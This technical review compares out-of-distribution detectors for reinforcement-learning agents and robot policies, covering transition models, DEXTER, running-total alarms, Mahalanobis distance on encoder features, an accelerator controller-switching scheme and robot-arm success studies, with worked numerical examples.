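*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates two problems an alarm should catch. In the first, the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training. In the second, the state is familiar, but actions no longer have the effects they had in training.

Their detector covers both with five networks that compress and then reconstruct the next state, given the current one. The networks tend to reconstruct the next state poorly when the transition was rare in training, whether the current state or the next one is unusual. The alarm goes off only if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold.

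Prashant and colleagues tested detectors on a lunar lander after changing the gravity, wind or turbulence, or disturbing the agent's actions. They did not test a Mahalanobis detector. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.76 for these changes and 0.85 for unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment. The type of transition model that did best in Mittag and colleagues' lander benchmark had an AUROC of only 0.65 in the changed environments, compared with an average of 0.87 over the nine faults in that benchmark. Rankings of detectors therefore depend on the faults and the agent.

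They say their threshold guarantees the share of unfamiliar transitions that the detector catches. However, they calibrate it on normal transitions, which alone can determine only the rate of false alarms. The share of faults caught also depends on how much each fault raises the reconstruction error.

Some faults are hard to detect even from a single transition. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which shifts a series of readings in a similar way. To imitate this, they added noise to the agent's readings from the start of a run. At a random moment, the noise changed from independent at each step to correlated over time, while its size stayed the same.

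In the simplest test, the readings are only this noise. Each reading has the same distribution before and after the change, so a Mahalanobis distance on single readings would have an AUROC of 0.5. The transition model also did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51.

Their own detector, DEXTER, reached 0.83 to 0.89. It computes many statistics over the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. It then applies isolation forests, which repeatedly split the data at random and treat a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

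The window is a disadvantage when a fault is severe. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the transition model had an AUROC of at least 0.90 for severe faults and raised the alarm within three steps on average. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.55 to 0.71, and it took at least 50 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

Their alarms use a running total of the scores instead of one score at a time. After each step, the total becomes

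S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where A_t is the latest score and Ā its average in normal runs. The alarm goes off when S_t passes a threshold chosen so that about 1% of normal runs would trigger it.

The same rule works with a rareness score. Suppose a fault shifts two Gaussian headways by a constant Mahalanobis distance of 1. The average squared distance, d², rises from 2 to 3, and the share of departures above the 95% threshold of 5.99 rises only from 5% to 13%. Over 50 independent departures, however, the sum of d² exceeds its fault-free average by about 50, more than three times its fault-free standard deviation of 14.

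A running total can grow without any fault if normal scores also rise late in a run, as they did for the lander. This may be one reason why the running-total detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark had an average AUROC of 0.495, the lowest of the eight detectors.

### What an encoder keeps

When the state is an image, the score needs features from an encoder, a network that turns the image into a shorter list of numbers. In the Atari study, Zhang and colleagues took these features from the policy network. Information that the encoder discards cannot affect the score. For example, if a linear encoder reduces 16,000 measurements to three features, the measurements can change in 15,997 independent directions without changing the distance.

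An autoencoder offers a partial check because its decoder is trained to rebuild the original image from the features. If the encoder has discarded something unusual, the decoder cannot restore it, and the reconstruction error rises. Mittag and colleagues warn that some autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar inputs too well for this to work.

The score can also fail even when the features contain the relevant information. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance can depend strongly on the length of the feature vector, so it can miss unfamiliar images whose vectors are short.

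Suppose, for example, that there are two features, and that familiar images have a mean of (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the first feature and 1 along the second. Two unfamiliar images have feature vectors at 45° to that mean, one of length 14 and one of length 4. The long vector has a d of 9.9, but the short one has a d of only 3.7, because short vectors lie close together whatever their direction. Dividing every vector by its length before fitting, as Mahalanobis++ does, gives both images the same score.

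In tests by Müller and Hein, this change let the detector catch unfamiliar images with short vectors. The detector also did better than nearest-neighbour distance and cosine similarity in every case tested. But those tests used image classifiers, and an agent's encoder may use a vector's length to represent something important, such as how close an obstacle is.

### Switching controllers in a particle accelerator

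*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* proposes using the score to choose which controller to use, rather than only to raise an alarm. The system is a simulated section of a particle accelerator with 22 magnets that focus the beam. A learned policy sets the strength of every magnet at once. It works quickly under the conditions it trained on, but a poor setting can drive the beam into the wall of the pipe.

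The fallback is extremum seeking, which adjusts the magnets in response to a measured score for beam quality. It needs no model of the accelerator and can follow changes in it. With 22 magnets it may be slow or settle on a mediocre setting, so it starts from the setting that the policy recommends. The switching rule is

- use the learned policy if d² ≤ τ;
- use extremum seeking if d² > τ.

An observation consists of the beam's width in two directions and the slopes of both widths, each at 4,000 points along the pipe. A variational autoencoder reduces these 16,000 numbers to three features. A version with two features rebuilt the beam less accurately, and its features were far from Gaussian.

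The reference for the score is a standard Gaussian, with a mean of zero and the identity matrix as its covariance matrix. Apart from a small ridge, the formula reduces to

d² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃²,

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three features. This is the squared Euclidean distance from the origin, so the encoder has to do all the work of scaling and decorrelating the measurements. (Mahalanobis++ would be useless here, because dividing each vector by its length would give every state a distance of 1.)

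During training, a penalty pushes the features towards a standard Gaussian, but its weight is only 0.001, so the features may not end up with a variance of 1. If each had a standard deviation of 2, a typical d would be about 3.2 instead of 1.6. Estimating the mean and covariance matrix from the encoded normal states would correct this, and the paper mentions it as a more general option.

The experiment tested the score by moving one magnet up to a metre along the pipe, which had never happened in training. It then compared 128 beam profiles from this drift with 8,192 normal ones. As the magnet moved, the profiles left the cloud of normal states, and both the distance and the reconstruction error increased. Normal profiles had Mahalanobis values of roughly 2 to 4, compared with about 5 to 6 for profiles with a large drift.

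The rule uses d², but the paper does not specify whether these values are squared. If they are, even the largest drifts fall below 7.81, the 95% threshold for d² with three Gaussian features. Under a standard Gaussian, about 11% of normal profiles, or more than 900 of the 8,192, would have a d² above 6. If the values are d, the normal profiles are farther from the mean than the Gaussian predicts, since only about a quarter of them should have a d between 2 and 4. The 95% threshold for d, 2.80, would then trigger the fallback during much of normal operation.

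Either way, the chi-squared formula gives a poor threshold, so τ has to be set from the distances of recorded normal profiles, for example with a conformal threshold. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* also treats τ as a value to calibrate, where a higher τ leaves the policy in control for longer before the switch to the fallback.

The score also depends on which profiles are treated as normal. The encoder was trained on profiles from random changes around one expert magnet setting, whereas the policy's training also varied the beam's initial conditions. The score may therefore rate some profiles as unusual even though the policy saw many like them in training.

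The experiment did not run the complete switching controller, so it did not test whether switching reduces beam loss. The controller might also switch back and forth repeatedly, because the score depends on the beam and not on the magnet's position. If extremum seeking restores a smooth beam, the distance may fall below τ, and the rule would return control to a policy that still cannot handle the moved magnet. The beam could then deteriorate again and trigger another switch. Requiring a long run of low scores before switching back would slow this cycle but not end it.

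### Distance and success on robot arms

Two studies of real robot arms compare the distance with the robot's success at its task, which is often what an operator wants to know. The policies in both studies learned by imitating human demonstrations, not from rewards, so there is no critic whose errors the distance could predict.

Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, let a person take over whenever a robot seemed to be heading for trouble, then added the corrections to its training data. The operators decided by eye when to take over, and the team calculated the Mahalanobis distances afterwards, for a task in which the robot scoops rice from one bowl into another within 45 seconds. They used 1,056 features from the policy's encoder and estimated the mean and covariance robustly with the minimum covariance determinant.

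The policy with the fewest demonstrations, 20, had the highest average distance and moved only 4 grams of rice per trial. Among better policies, the distance was a poor predictor of performance. One trained on 60 full demonstrations moved 41 grams, and one trained on 20 full demonstrations and 40 takeovers moved 49 grams, but their distances were similar. Each policy also has its own encoder, so the same distance can mean different things for two policies.

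In one trial that Moletta and colleagues examined closely, the weakest policy moved the spoon outside the target bowl after about 25 seconds and got stuck. Its distance peaked at about 160. Two stronger policies started the same trial at about 40, which is less extreme than it sounds because a typical d with 1,056 Gaussian features is 32.5. Their distances also peaked near the end, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance is better at revealing that a robot has failed or got stuck than at predicting how well it will do. A peak at the moment of failure doesn't show whether the distance rises early enough for someone to prevent the failure.

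The link with success was much clearer in the second study. Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026), in *VG-Steer*, tested a robot that puts a cable into a bag. They fitted a Gaussian to 110 positions on the table where the gripper had closed during 28 demonstrations. They placed the cable at 16 spots, three times each, and calculated each starting position's distance from the fitted mean. They repeated the test with their new method, which steers the policy's movements towards those of an earlier successful run without retraining the policy.

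| Distance of the cable (d) | Successes without steering | Successes with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2 to 4.5 | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Above 4.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

According to a curve fitted to the individual trials, the unsteered robot succeeds half the time at a distance of 2.8. Stopping every trial with a d above 2 would have caught all 31 of the unsteered robot's failures but also interrupted 8 of its 17 successes.

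The score works well here because its two features, the coordinates of the cable, directly affect whether the robot can reach it. The covariance matrix contributes little because the standard deviations are similar (6.2 and 5.6 cm) and the correlation is only −0.07. Euclidean distance from the mean would rank the positions almost as well. The three trials at each position are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 48 separate positions would provide.

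Steering changes which distances are dangerous. It moves the halfway point from 2.8 to 3.4. The same alarm at 2 would still catch every failure, but it would now interrupt 17 of 26 successes. An engineer who improves a policy therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the distances have not changed.

In another experiment with the same robot, the cause of failure was not among the features. Bucker and colleagues placed a cable, a banana and a spoon together in the familiar part of the table and told the robot which one to bag. Without steering, it went for the wrong object in 11 of 24 trials. The positions were ordinary, so a distance computed from them would have given no warning.
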